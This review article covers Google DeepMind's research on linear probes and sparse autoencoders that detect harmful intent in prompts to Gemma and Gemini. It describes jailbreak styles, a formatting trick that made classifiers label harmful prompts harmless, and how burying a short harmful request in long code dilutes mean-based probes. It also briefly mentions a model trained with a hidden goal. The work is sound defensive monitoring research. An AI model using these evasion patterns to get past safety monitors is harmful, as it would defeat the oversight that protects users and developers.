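# Linear probes and sparse autoencoders for detecting harmful intent: Google DeepMind's work, 2025–2026

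## Probes, sparse autoencoders and what was expected of them before March 2025

Linear probes and sparse autoencoders are tools for reading the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. One proposed use is detecting when a user wants help with something harmful, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Google DeepMind published two studies of this use. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on its interpretability team reported that detectors built on sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes on the open model Gemma 2 9B. The team cut back its sparse autoencoder research as a result. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) then found, in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, that simple probes perform poorly on very long prompts to the commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash. They proposed new designs, and their findings informed probes that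 now run in Gemini.

### Why monitor prompts, and why do it with activations

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get the model to comply anyway, often by presenting the request as role-play. Kramár and colleagues consider current refusal training too easy to break to serve as the only defence. They add monitoring, a separate check on prompts while the model is in use, so that an attacker has to get past both. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) also point out that building the check into the model itself risks side effects on its performance and makes the defence harder to patch, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a study from the AI company Anthropic.

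The monitor is meant to detect harmful intent, so a prompt is labelled harmful if it asks for something harmful, whether or not the model complies. A prompt that contains a successful jailbreak therefore still counts as harmful.

An obvious way to monitor a language model is to have a second one read every prompt, but this is expensive. According to Cunningham and colleagues, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen prompts for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet, and a screening model as capable as the one it monitors could double the cost.

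The guarded model has already processed the prompt. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called an activation. In the open model Llama-3.1-8B, an activation has 4,096 entries. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. The simplest kind needs one multiplication per entry, or about four thousand per token, while the model itself performs billions. Cunningham and colleagues put the extra compute for such a probe at 0.1%, an illustrative figure because the real architecture is confidential. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimated that their probes needed about a millionth of the compute of language-model monitors with similar accuracy.

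### Linear probes and their errors

A linear probe takes an activation x and computes

score = w·x + b

Here w holds one weight for each entry of x, w·x is the sum of each entry times its weight, and b is a constant. A probe that can use every entry is called dense. To train the probe, a developer collects prompts labelled "harmful" or "benign", runs them through the model, records the activations and fits w and b so that harmful prompts score high. A few hundred labelled prompts are enough, according to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026). Each token has its own activation, so the developer also has to choose whether to read one token, usually the last, or combine them all.

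The developer sets a threshold for the probe's score and flags every prompt above it. The false positive rate is the share of benign prompts that the probe flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful prompts that it misses. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a probe's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random benign one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1.0, and random guessing gives 0.5.

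A monitor with a high AUROC can still be too unreliable to use alone. If one prompt in 10,000 were harmful, a false positive rate of 1% would mean about a hundred false alarms for every harmful prompt. McKenzie and colleagues built probes to detect conversations that might lead to significant harm. Their best probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on the development datasets. With the threshold set for 1% false positives, it caught 43% of such conversations in the test data.

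### Spurious cues

These figures also depend on where the test prompts come from. A distribution shift is a difference in kind between the data a classifier learned from and the data it is later applied to, which are then called out of distribution. A probe can do perfectly on data like its training data and badly after a shift because it has learned a spurious cue, a pattern that happened to match the label in training but has nothing to do with harm.

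As an invented example, suppose an activation had only two entries. The first is 1 for a question and 0 for an instruction, and the second measures how dangerous the topic is, from 0 to 1. In the training data, every benign prompt is a question on a mild topic, and every harmful prompt is an instruction on a dangerous one. The linear boundary with the widest margin between the two groups has w = (−5, 3) and b = 1, with a threshold of 0.

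| Invented prompt type | Question entry | Danger entry | Score | Verdict | In training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign question | 1 | 0.2 | −3.4 | benign | yes |
| Harmful instruction | 0 | 0.8 | 3.4 | harmful | yes |
| Harmful question | 1 | 0.8 | −1.6 | benign (wrong) | no |
| Benign instruction | 0 | 0.2 | 1.6 | harmful (wrong) | no |

The probe's AUROC on the training data is 1.0. When all four types of prompt are equally common, the cue no longer predicts harm. The probe then misses half the harmful prompts and flags half the benign ones, and its AUROC drops to 0.75. A probe that used only the danger entry would have stayed at 1.0, but it would have had no advantage on the training data. Training gives the question entry the larger weight because it separates the two groups by 1, compared with 0.6 for the danger entry.

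DeepMind's team had almost exactly this problem, because only the benign prompts in an early version of its training data included questions. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) later measured how severe the effect can be. Their probes were over 98% accurate on prompts from the datasets used to train them. On malicious prompts from two other collections, accuracy never exceeded 44%, and in one case it was zero. Simple word-count classifiers did nearly as well as the probes on the original data. When the researchers rewrote whole datasets of malicious prompts to be harmless, for example by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread", the probes still flagged most of them.

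Tsatsos's results were more mixed. On a test set whose safe and unsafe prompts contain the same alarming words, probes beat classifiers given only the text by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC, so they were detecting more than vocabulary. On another benchmark, the probes still flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that only sounded harmful.

### Sparse autoencoders and the hope for sparse probes

Unlike in the invented example, most individual entries in a real activation have no meaning. Much interpretability research therefore assumes that a model represents concepts as directions, and that each activation is roughly the sum of a few directions out of a very large number. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to find those directions without labels. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used one to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model,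 and much larger SAEs followed.

An SAE has two steps, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write as

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list f(x), whose entries are called latents. The function σ sets most latents to zero, and the few that remain nonzero are active on that token. The decoder then multiplies each active latent by its own direction, a column of the matrix W_dec, and adds the results to give x̂, a reconstruction of x. For Gemma 2 9B, whose activations have roughly 3,500 entries, DeepMind had released SAEs with up to a million latents.

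Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is λ times the number of active latents, so λ sets the penalty for each one. In older SAEs, the penalty was on the sum of the latents' values instead of the number of active latents. After training, researchers look at the texts on which a latent is active and try to describe what those texts have in common. One latent in a Gemma SAE, for example, is active on mentions of living rooms.

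A k-sparse SAE probe is a linear classifier that uses only k of the SAE's latents. Developers usually choose these by running the labelled prompts through the SAE, computing each latent's mean value on harmful and on benign prompts, and keeping the k latents whose two means differ most. They then fit one weight per chosen latent and a constant, as for an ordinary linear probe.

Researchers hoped that such a probe would generalise better than a dense probe under distribution shift. Smith and colleagues had assumed that harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger and violence, and that the SAE would represent each with one latent or a small cluster. A probe limited to those latents should have little room for spurious cues, whereas a dense probe has thousands of weights and can pick up many faint ones. Researchers did not expect the SAE probe to beat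 a dense probe on the data it was trained on, because the SAE loses some of the information in the activation and a dense probe can put its weights wherever they help.

The argument has a weakness, because a small k keeps out cues that are faint or spread over many latents, but not a strong cue that has its own latent. If the two entries in the invented example were latents and k were 1, the selection rule would pick the question entry, because the means differ most there.

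The test also mattered outside security, because no one has a list of the true concepts inside a language model to check an SAE against. Researchers had therefore mostly graded SAEs on how well they reconstruct activations. Beating ordinary methods at a practical task would be better evidence that the latents capture something real.

### Two tests before DeepMind's

Anthropic published the first of these studies in October 2024. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained some classifiers on raw activations and others on SAE latents to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons. They asked readers to treat the work as preliminary.

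The latents had a slight advantage over raw activations on synthetic test prompts, but only with max-pooling, which keeps each latent's highest value in the prompt. On the one human dataset, reading the last token worked better than max-pooling, and raw activations did slightly better than latents in the larger of the two models. The most encouraging result was on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or converted into computer encodings, where the classifier on latents reached an AUROC of 0.96, against 0.90 for raw activations.

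The same study contains evidence against the hypothesis. One latent with a large weight towards "harmless" was active on requests for academic formatting, such as a word count or italic headers. The researchers added each of three such requests to 300 harmful prompts. Both the classifier on latents and the one on raw activations labelled almost all of the 900 resulting prompts harmless. Using latents did not keep the cue out of the classifier, but it had the benefit of making the cue easy to find. When the team looked for similar weaknesses through the raw activations, the attacks it came up with were far less effective.

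*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) was a second, much broader test, carried out at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. An earlier post from the project by Kantamneni and Engels, *SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!*, reported encouraging results on more than 60 datasets. SAE probes beat the baselines 27% of the time, and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 training examples. It also reported that they won on more than 60% of datasets when many of the training labels were wrong.

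In the February 2025 paper, researchers extended the comparison to 113 datasets, on subjects from grammar to hate speech, and the advantage disappeared. To measure what a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes available, they picked the best of five ordinary methods for each dataset on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. They then added SAE probes with k = 16 and k = 128 and repeated the choice. With plentiful, balanced data, an SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes also brought no meaningful gain when data were scarce (as few as two examples) or classes were imbalanced (as little as 5% of one class). With noisy labels, validation data are themselves unreliable, so the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, the standard dense probe, and again found no advantage.

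Kantamneni and colleagues also investigated why Anthropic had found an advantage for SAE probes. When both the SAE probes and the baseline used only the last token, SAE probes won 2.2% of the time. Max-pooling the SAE latents across tokens raised that to 19.6%, but the baseline still used a single token. Anthropic had max-pooled its baseline too, but max-pooling works poorly on raw activations because their individual entries carry no particular meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore built a baseline that learns which tokens to weight most heavily and averages over the prompt accordingly. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7% against this baseline. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had also reported that SAE latents beat ordinary probes on safety-related data, but its baselines used only one token.

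The paper's main comparisons all used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, chosen because the baselines did best there. This limitation favours the baselines, because the comparisons would not show whether a few latents capture a concept neatly at some other layer.

The most relevant evidence on the generalisation hypothesis comes from eight datasets with a deliberate shift between training and test prompts. Logistic regression generally held up better than the SAE probe. Spurious cues explained only a little of the difference, since removing latents that looked irrelevant to the task helped modestly on two of the three datasets examined. The larger problem was that a latent could have a clear meaning that fit the task and still be too narrow to work after the shift. The "living room" latent identified English sentences containing that phrase with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the researchers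 translated the test prompts into French, because the latent was not active on the French phrase. None of the eight datasets involved harmful requests or jailbreaks, which DeepMind's team was testing in parallel.

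## The March 2025 test of sparse autoencoders against linear probes

Smith and colleagues wanted to know whether SAEs could already do something useful. Their team had put a lot of its effort into SAEs, hoping they would eventually help with hard problems such as catching a deceptive model. They reasoned that if this hope was sound, SAEs should make some easier task possible now. They chose detecting harmful intent because they could score it objectively, other people cared about it, and a sparse probe seemed likely to do better on unfamiliar jailbreaks. They published the results as an informal post because they thought the work didn't suit a paper.

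### How the team built the test

All the results are for Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, not Gemini. The probes use activations from layer 20, where performance was most reliable.

The training data combined harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset with ordinary instructions from Alpaca. To make both classes harder to recognise, the team added jailbreaks to harmful prompts so that they looked less harmful. It also made hard negatives, which are benign prompts that resemble harmful ones, by keeping the text of a harmful request but asking for something innocuous, such as its word count. The out-of-distribution set used different source datasets, jailbreaks and harmless rewordings.

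| | Training and validation | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Source datasets | HarmBench (harmful), Alpaca (benign) | AdvBench (harmful), a benchmark of benign prompts that look toxic, internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | Four | Two others |
| Harmless rewordings | Count the words; ignore this item in a list | Repeat the text in capitals; list synonyms for key words |
| Examples | 4,046 and 1,014 | 3,850 |

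Where the team had jailbreaks of different strengths, it trained on the weaker ones to make the test harder. But many of the jailbreaks it tried were variations on role-play, so the new ones partly resembled those in training. The team also avoided jailbreaks that added too many tokens, because they slowed the experiments. The test therefore provides little evidence about very long prompts, on which simple probes later failed.

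The team compared taking the highest value across all of a prompt's tokens with reading only the token that closes the user's turn. Taking the highest value was only slightly better, whereas Bricken and colleagues had found that it helped SAE probes considerably. Smith and colleagues suggested that Gemma gathers information about harm in the closing token, which would leave little to gain from reading the others.

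Early results with the SAEs DeepMind had already released were disappointing, and the team suspected that the training data was the cause. These SAEs had learned from the chat model's activations on general text formatted as user prompts, without the model's replies. To make the comparison fair, the team finetuned them (trained them a little further) on real chat data. Training new SAEs from scratch on chat data worked about as well. Adding the probe's own prompts to the finetuning data made no significant difference.

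### Results

The dense linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on both the training and validation data and about 0.999 out of distribution. The team had not expected any method to do this well.

A probe that used a single SAE latent was much worse and could not fit the training data. Finetuning the SAE on chat data closed about half the gap to the dense probe. The best single latent from a finetuned SAE came close to the dense probe in some cases but never matched it.

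The team then tried k-sparse probes with k between 2 and 50. The post is inconsistent about how many latents were necessary. According to its summary, about 20 were needed to fit the training data, but according to its results section, 5 or more largely closed the gap to the dense probe. The k-sparse probes were nearly perfect on prompts like those in training and distinctly worse out of distribution. The team had predicted the opposite. Two methods of choosing the latents gave similar results, so the selection method probably did not cause the drop.

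Another experiment removed the limit on k. The team trained a dense probe on x̂, the SAE's reconstruction of the activation, and compared it with a dense probe on the activation itself.

| AUROC lost by using the reconstruction | Training | Test, same distribution | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Finetuned SAE | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On familiar data the loss is negligible. On out-of-distribution data, the probe on activations ranks the benign prompt above the harmful one in at most about one in a thousand pairs, compared with about one in twenty for the probe on the original SAE's reconstruction. The SAE therefore discards information that matters for recognising harm in unfamiliar prompts, and if that information is gone, no choice of latents can fully make up for it.

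In a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said that a jailbroken model still represents the prompt as harmful, but the jailbreak stops that representation from leading to a refusal. A probe on an earlier layer can detect the representation. However, he thought people would be more impressed by the linear probe's 99.9% score than they should be. Attackers have had years of practice at getting models to comply and very little at fooling probes, so a test on existing jailbreaks cannot show how well a probe would work once people tried to evade it.

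### The flaw that the latents exposed

SAEs did help find spurious cues in the data. In an early version of the experiment, Smith and colleagues looked at which latents best separated HarmBench from Alpaca. One of the best was active on question marks, which led them to discover that only the benign prompts included questions. They also found differences in formatting, such as prompts ending in brackets, and removed these cues before running the main comparison.

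The cleaning also helped the linear probe, which complicates the result. If trained on the original data, the probe would presumably have learned the same cues and generalised less well. The team was not sure it would have noticed the question marks using linear probes alone, except by reading through the data. But Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar flaws without an SAE, by searching a large body of text for the passages that a linear probe scored highest. SAEs may therefore just be a more convenient way to find such flaws.

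A developer can also use this method without an SAE for the model the probe will monitor. The flaw is in the dataset, so an SAE for a small open model can expose it before the developer trains a probe on a larger one.

### Why the SAE probes fell short

A probe can also fail by learning noise, meaning patterns in the training examples that don't hold in any new data. Smith and colleagues ruled this out because both types of probe were almost perfect on new data of the same kind. The SAE probes must have relied more on spurious cues or captured less of what really indicates harm.

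The team had four candidate explanations:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help a sparse probe.
- It may be a simple combination, but of concepts that the SAE has not learned cleanly.
- The SAE's dictionary may lack some of the necessary directions, so that the probe has to approximate them with others.
- Spurious cues may have latents of their own, which a sparse probe can select as easily as any other.

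The team guessed that several of these explanations were true at once. The first would be a fundamental problem for SAEs, unless harmful intent is just a vague category that depends on the labellers' values, in which case it is odd that a linear probe generalises so well. The second and third would be reasons to train better SAEs. The losses on reconstructions fit the third well, and the gains from finetuning fit both the second and the third. The fourth seems less likely to be the main cause, because the team had already removed the cues it could find.

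Nanda gave 80,000 Hours an example of how an SAE can learn a concept badly. Suppose a model represents both "this word starts with E" and "this word is *elephant*". Both are present on the word "elephant", but training penalises the SAE for every active latent. The SAE can reduce this penalty by storing the first-letter information in the "elephant" latent. The other latent then represents "starts with E, except for *elephant*", perhaps with other exceptions too. Researchers call this feature absorption. If the same thing happened to a latent for violence, it could be inactive on violent prompts that have a more specific latent, and a probe that uses only a few latents might miss those prompts.

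### The dispute over what the test showed

Nanda argued on social media that a complete and crisp decomposition of activations into concepts should have done better on this task. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disagreed, arguing that even if an SAE perfectly decomposed activations into concepts people understand, a sparse probe on its latents might generalise no better than a dense one. He thought the experiment tested a different claim, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, and that the arguments for this claim had always been fairly weak. If the claim failed, he thought, it would count against interpretability in general as a way to build classifiers, not against SAEs in particular.

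Nanda replied that if SAEs were justified by their usefulness, they had to be useful on tasks people care about, and that this was one of those tasks. He would have accepted a slightly worse score, but a large gap suggested to him that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because the model has no single concept of harmful intent or because the SAEs were poor.

Marks accepted that poor reconstruction is a reason to think less of SAEs in particular. But he did not consider a linear probe an interpretability method when it is used purely as a classifier, since nobody examines the direction it finds. He argued that when such a probe outperforms SAEs, researchers should conclude that interpretability as a whole is less necessary than they had thought. Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the post, said he had become less optimistic about interpretability more broadly.

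A commenter on the post by Smith and colleagues argued that the SAE probe starts at a disadvantage because an SAE is lossy and nearly linear. The mathematics largely supports this. For a single token, a k-sparse SAE probe computes

score = Σⱼ vⱼ σ(eⱼ·x + bⱼ) + c

where the sum runs over the k chosen latents, vⱼ is the probe's weight for latent j, and eⱼ and bⱼ are that latent's encoder weights and constant. In the type of SAE that DeepMind used, σ leaves the value of an active latent unchanged. As long as the same latents stay active, the score is therefore a weighted sum of the entries of x, and a dense probe with w = Σⱼ vⱼeⱼ over the active latents would give the same score up to a constant. The SAE probe can do something extra only when latents switch on or off.

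An SAE probe is thus unlikely to outperform a dense probe by computing something the dense probe cannot. Its only advantage would be the one the team had hoped for, better generalisation from using few latents. The commenter pointed out that this works only if the latents match the definition of harm used to label the benchmark. The model might have a slightly different concept of harm that agrees with the labels most of the time, and an SAE that correctly found this concept would still score worse than a dense probe. The commenter suggested testing SAEs on the model's own behaviour instead, for example by predicting whether the model will refuse a request.

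Given these objections, the sparse probes' poorer performance is weaker evidence that SAEs decompose activations badly. Smith and colleagues had conceded much of this in the post, writing that they were no longer sure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe out of distribution. Probes also did worse on SAE reconstructions, which is better evidence because that experiment did not limit the number of latents and directly measured what the SAE had left out.

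Marks proposed a test he would consider fair, in which a person reads descriptions of the latents and decides which latents the classifier may use. This approach could help when a developer knows about a spurious cue but cannot collect data without it. Marks and others had used it to remove gender cues from a classifier that predicts people's professions. He acknowledged it later turned out that simply deleting gendered words worked well on the same task. Another commenter doubted that the problem would come up often in practice, because developers could put the same effort into collecting better data.

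### The cutback and the pragmatic strategy

The team decided to stop prioritising fundamental SAE research, at least for now. Smith and colleagues wrote that the probing results were disheartening but would not have been enough on their own to justify this. Kantamneni and colleagues had found little benefit from SAE probes across many datasets, and other groups had reported poor results using SAEs to remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour. SAEs also had known defects, including feature absorption, missing concepts and latents that fail to activate when they should. Most of their successes against proper baselines were on narrow or contrived tasks.

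The resources SAEs required also mattered. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that DeepMind's SAEs for Gemma 2 had taken about 20 petabytes of storage and roughly as much computing power as training GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020.

The authors did not call SAEs useless, though Nanda later said that people had often misread the post that way. He had written it a little provocatively because he thought the field was putting too much effort into one technique. He still thought SAEs were good for finding things that researchers do not know to look for. In one experiment at Anthropic, teams competed to find a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model, and a team with access to an SAE won. Marks, who worked on the experiment, noted, however, that searching the training data by meaning had since proved a good alternative.

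In December 2025 the team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models as completely as possible to working on problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. Researchers now measure progress on "proxy tasks", which are concrete, track the larger goal and give objective feedback. They start with the simplest methods, such as prompting and probing, and develop more complex ones only when those fail. The harmful intent test had followed much the same pattern. The team now thought it would have learned more about SAEs in 2024 if it had used proxy tasks from the start instead of measuring how well SAEs reconstruct activations.

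Some researchers prefer the older approach. They argue, in Nanda's summary for 80,000 Hours, that a method that loses to simple baselines now may beat them after a few more years of work, and that ambitious research may be the best way to find useful tools, as it was with SAEs. Nanda thought this was a reasonable reading of the evidence but did not share it.

### New SAEs after the cutback

On 19 December 2025, the same team released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and related tools for all five sizes of the open model Gemma 3. McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters to produce it. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team acknowledged that the release might seem at odds with its decision to deprioritise fundamental research on SAEs, but hoped that other researchers would find these ones useful.

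Some changes in the release address problems from the March post. Every SAE has a version finetuned on chats with replies from the Gemma model itself. The team used Matryoshka training, which reduces feature absorption, and added a penalty that eliminated latents active on more than 10% of tokens. In their technical paper, McDougall and colleagues wrote that they were less excited about new SAE designs than about using SAEs to debug strange behaviour in models. Their list of open problems includes finding practical tasks on which to compare SAEs with simple baselines.

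### Later evidence for and against SAE probes

A month after DeepMind's post, Tillman and Mossing of OpenAI reported more favourable results for SAEs in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025). They trained probes on GPT-4o activations to detect harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Their SAE probes usually used 1,000 of the SAE's roughly half a million latents, taking each latent's highest value in the text. These probes generally beat probes on raw activations, and Tillman and Mossing recommended them when a developer lacks the compute to run the model again for monitoring.

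However, the SAE probes used every token, while the main raw-activation probe used only the last one. Taking the maximum or average of raw activations across tokens did not help, but the study did not include a baseline that learns which tokens to weight. Kantamneni and colleagues had found that such a baseline removed much of the SAE's apparent advantage. The sentiment results also suggest that the number of tokens matters more than the SAE. In the sentiment task, the signal seems to be concentrated in the last token, and SAE probes that scanned the whole text did worse than last-token probes when training data were scarce.

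The SAE probes did not generalise better either. Tillman and Mossing tested two shifts, from English to other languages and between single messages and conversations, each for harassment and violence. In two of the four cases, SAE probes did worse after the shift than last-token probes that had scored the same before it. The change of language caused the most trouble, although Bricken and colleagues had found that SAE latents had an advantage on translated prompts. A third method adds a question to the end of the text, such as whether the passage contains violence, and applies a linear probe to the last token. It matched or beat the ordinary last-token probe after every shift, but it requires another run of the model.

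In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) investigated whether SAEs find real concepts. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained SAEs that had the correct number of latents. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, the SAEs accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations. Yet three of the four SAE designs, including DeepMind's preferred JumpReLU, recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them the most common ones. The fourth design recovered 43%.

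The researchers then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with some parts kept at or near random values. The single best latent from these SAEs classified texts by properties such as topic or sentiment with an accuracy of 0.69, compared with 0.72 for normal SAEs. An SAE has tens of thousands of latents, so some will match almost any label by chance. A latent that separates harmful from benign prompts in the training data may therefore not represent harm, which would help explain why DeepMind's sparse probes did well on familiar prompts and worse on new ones.

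Korznikov and colleagues did not test harmful intent or distribution shifts, and they presented their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a final judgment on the method. Their results on artificial data support the view that DeepMind's SAEs were missing necessary concepts. The results are also consistent with the possibility that Marks raised, because if current SAEs recover so few of the true directions, DeepMind's experiment cannot show how a sparse probe would perform with a good SAE.

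## January 2026: probes for very long prompts to Gemini

DeepMind's 2025 test used fairly short prompts to a small open model. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and prompt length was a serious problem when some of the same researchers helped Google add probes to Gemini. Kramár and colleagues described this work in January 2026. None of their probes uses an SAE.

Their main experiments cover only cyberattacks and use only Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cyberattacks are hard to monitor for because a request for help with an attack can look much like a request from someone defending a network, and both resemble ordinary programming questions, which are far more common. The probes use activations from the layer halfway through the model, taken from the user's prompts but not Gemini's replies.

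### Training data, test data and the weighted error

The training set had 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short ordinary prompts and 41 attacks spread over several conversation turns. Training also included hard negatives, according to another part of the paper, but this breakdown does not list them. The researchers left out long prompts, which are expensive to train on, to test whether a probe trained on short prompts would work on long ones.

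Every test set differs from the training data in some way. The ordinary prompts in the test set come from a different Google product and are all about coding. To make long benign prompts, the researchers took ordinary coding requests, had Gemini recall related code repositories, and pasted that code before or after the request. These prompts average more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers built long attacks similarly, placing the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. They removed 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because these overlapped with requests in the training data, leaving 436. These tests measure whether a probe can find a short harmful request in a large amount of code. They do not cover long prompts in which the harmful intent is spread throughout.

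To compare probes on a single number, Kramár and colleagues averaged the error rates eᵢ on the different test sets, with weights wᵢ:

weighted error = Σᵢ wᵢeᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

The weight is 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on hard negatives. One extra percentage point of false positives on ordinary traffic raises the error as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. The researchers gave ordinary traffic the largest weight because attacks are rare, and hard negatives the smallest because they could accept occasionally flagging a harmless security question. They set each probe's threshold to minimise this weighted average on validation data, then computed it on the test data.

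The paper's separate error rates are a safer guide than its weighted scores, which can look good even when a classifier fails badly. The researchers first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, and under that weighting one probe ranked third of 15 classifiers while missing 92% of long attacks. They raised the weight because the resulting thresholds let too many attacks through. Applying the final weights to the error rates in the main table also does not reproduce the paper's scores.

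### Why averages fail on long prompts

The simplest probe in the study scores each of a prompt's n tokens with a linear probe and takes the mean:

score = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ

This probe missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones. It also missed 70.48% of the jailbreaks that the researchers made by applying known methods to short attacks.

A probe that averages its scores over all tokens can miss a short harmful request in a long prompt. Suppose a prompt has 900,000 tokens, of which 100 consecutive tokens are a harmful request and score +5 each, while the rest are code and score −1 each. The mean is about −1, so a probe with a threshold of 0 misses the request. If the same request came with only 100 tokens of code, the mean would be +2 and the probe would catch it.

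An attention probe is the kind of baseline that Kantamneni and colleagues had used, which learns how to weight the tokens. In Kramár and colleagues' version, a small neural network first converts each activation xⱼ into a shorter list yⱼ, so the probe is no longer linear. One set of learned weights, q, then determines how much each token counts, and another, v, gives the token its score:

score = Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)

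The probe has several pairs of q and v, called heads, and adds up their scores. It missed 2.40% of existing jailbreaks but 87.88% of long attacks. In the invented example, each token of the harmful request would need about 1,800 times the weight of a code token to bring the average above zero. With only 100 tokens of code, each harmful token would need just a fifth of a code token's weight. Training on short prompts therefore does little to teach the probe such a large difference in weight. In one passage, the paper says that attention probes raise too many false alarms on long prompts, but in its results this probe flagged none of the long benign prompts.

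Classifiers that read the text itself have a similar problem. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. They hid short harmful passages in neutral Wikipedia text. On average, the guards caught 76% of the passages when the whole text was 256 words long and 25% when it was about 32,000. When they instead filled the space by repeating the harmful passage, detection fell only from 85% to 68%. Most of the loss therefore came from the shrinking share of harmful text rather than from length itself. Splitting the text into chunks and checking each one separately helped.

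### From the mean to the maximum

A probe can avoid dilution by looking for the strongest evidence anywhere in the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues had proposed an exponential moving average, which uses a linear probe trained with the mean but combines its token scores differently at test time:

Eⱼ = 0.5(w·xⱼ) + 0.5Eⱼ₋₁, starting from E₀ = 0

score = maxⱼ Eⱼ

Each new token gets half the weight, so the latest four tokens make up about 94% of the average. On Gemini, this rule cut the share of missed long attacks from 99.13% to 1.73%. However, the probe flagged 13.55% of long benign prompts and 75.41% of benign conversations that resembled multi-turn attacks.

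DeepMind's MultiMax design does not average at all. Each head h takes the score of its highest-scoring token:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ(vₕ·yⱼ)

Harmless text can no longer dilute a harmful request, but every extra token is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose each benign token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. The probe would flag about 0.5% of benign prompts with 500 tokens, but almost every benign prompt with 900,000. False alarms were also common on Gemini. A MultiMax probe with 20 heads caught every long attack but flagged 82.14% of long benign prompts. A probe trained with attention and switched to the maximum for testing also caught every long attack, and it flagged 43.97% of the long benign prompts.

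The design the researchers selected is a compromise, which they call the max of rolling means attention probe. It computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest. For one head, with the window ending at token t:

v̄ₜ = Σⱼ αⱼ(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ αⱼ, where j runs from t − 9 to t and αⱼ = exp(q·yⱼ)

score = maxₜ v̄ₜ

In the invented example, the highest-scoring window lies inside the harmful request and scores +5, however much code surrounds it. A stray token at +5 among nine at −1 does not cause a false alarm, because with equal weights the window averages −0.4. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic, also recommends averaging over neighbouring tokens, because otherwise one token with a falsely high score could flag an entire text.

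These calculations need little compute or memory, even for a million tokens. A moving average stores only one number between tokens, and a window of ten stores ten scores. An attention probe can update its weighted average as each token arrives, keeping two numbers per head.

### Results on Gemini

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged | Weighted test error |
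|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear, moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention, maximum at test time | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% | 21.93% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% | 38.14% |
| Rolling means with attention (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve | 9.74% | 4.76% | 1.72% | 2.53% |
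| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |

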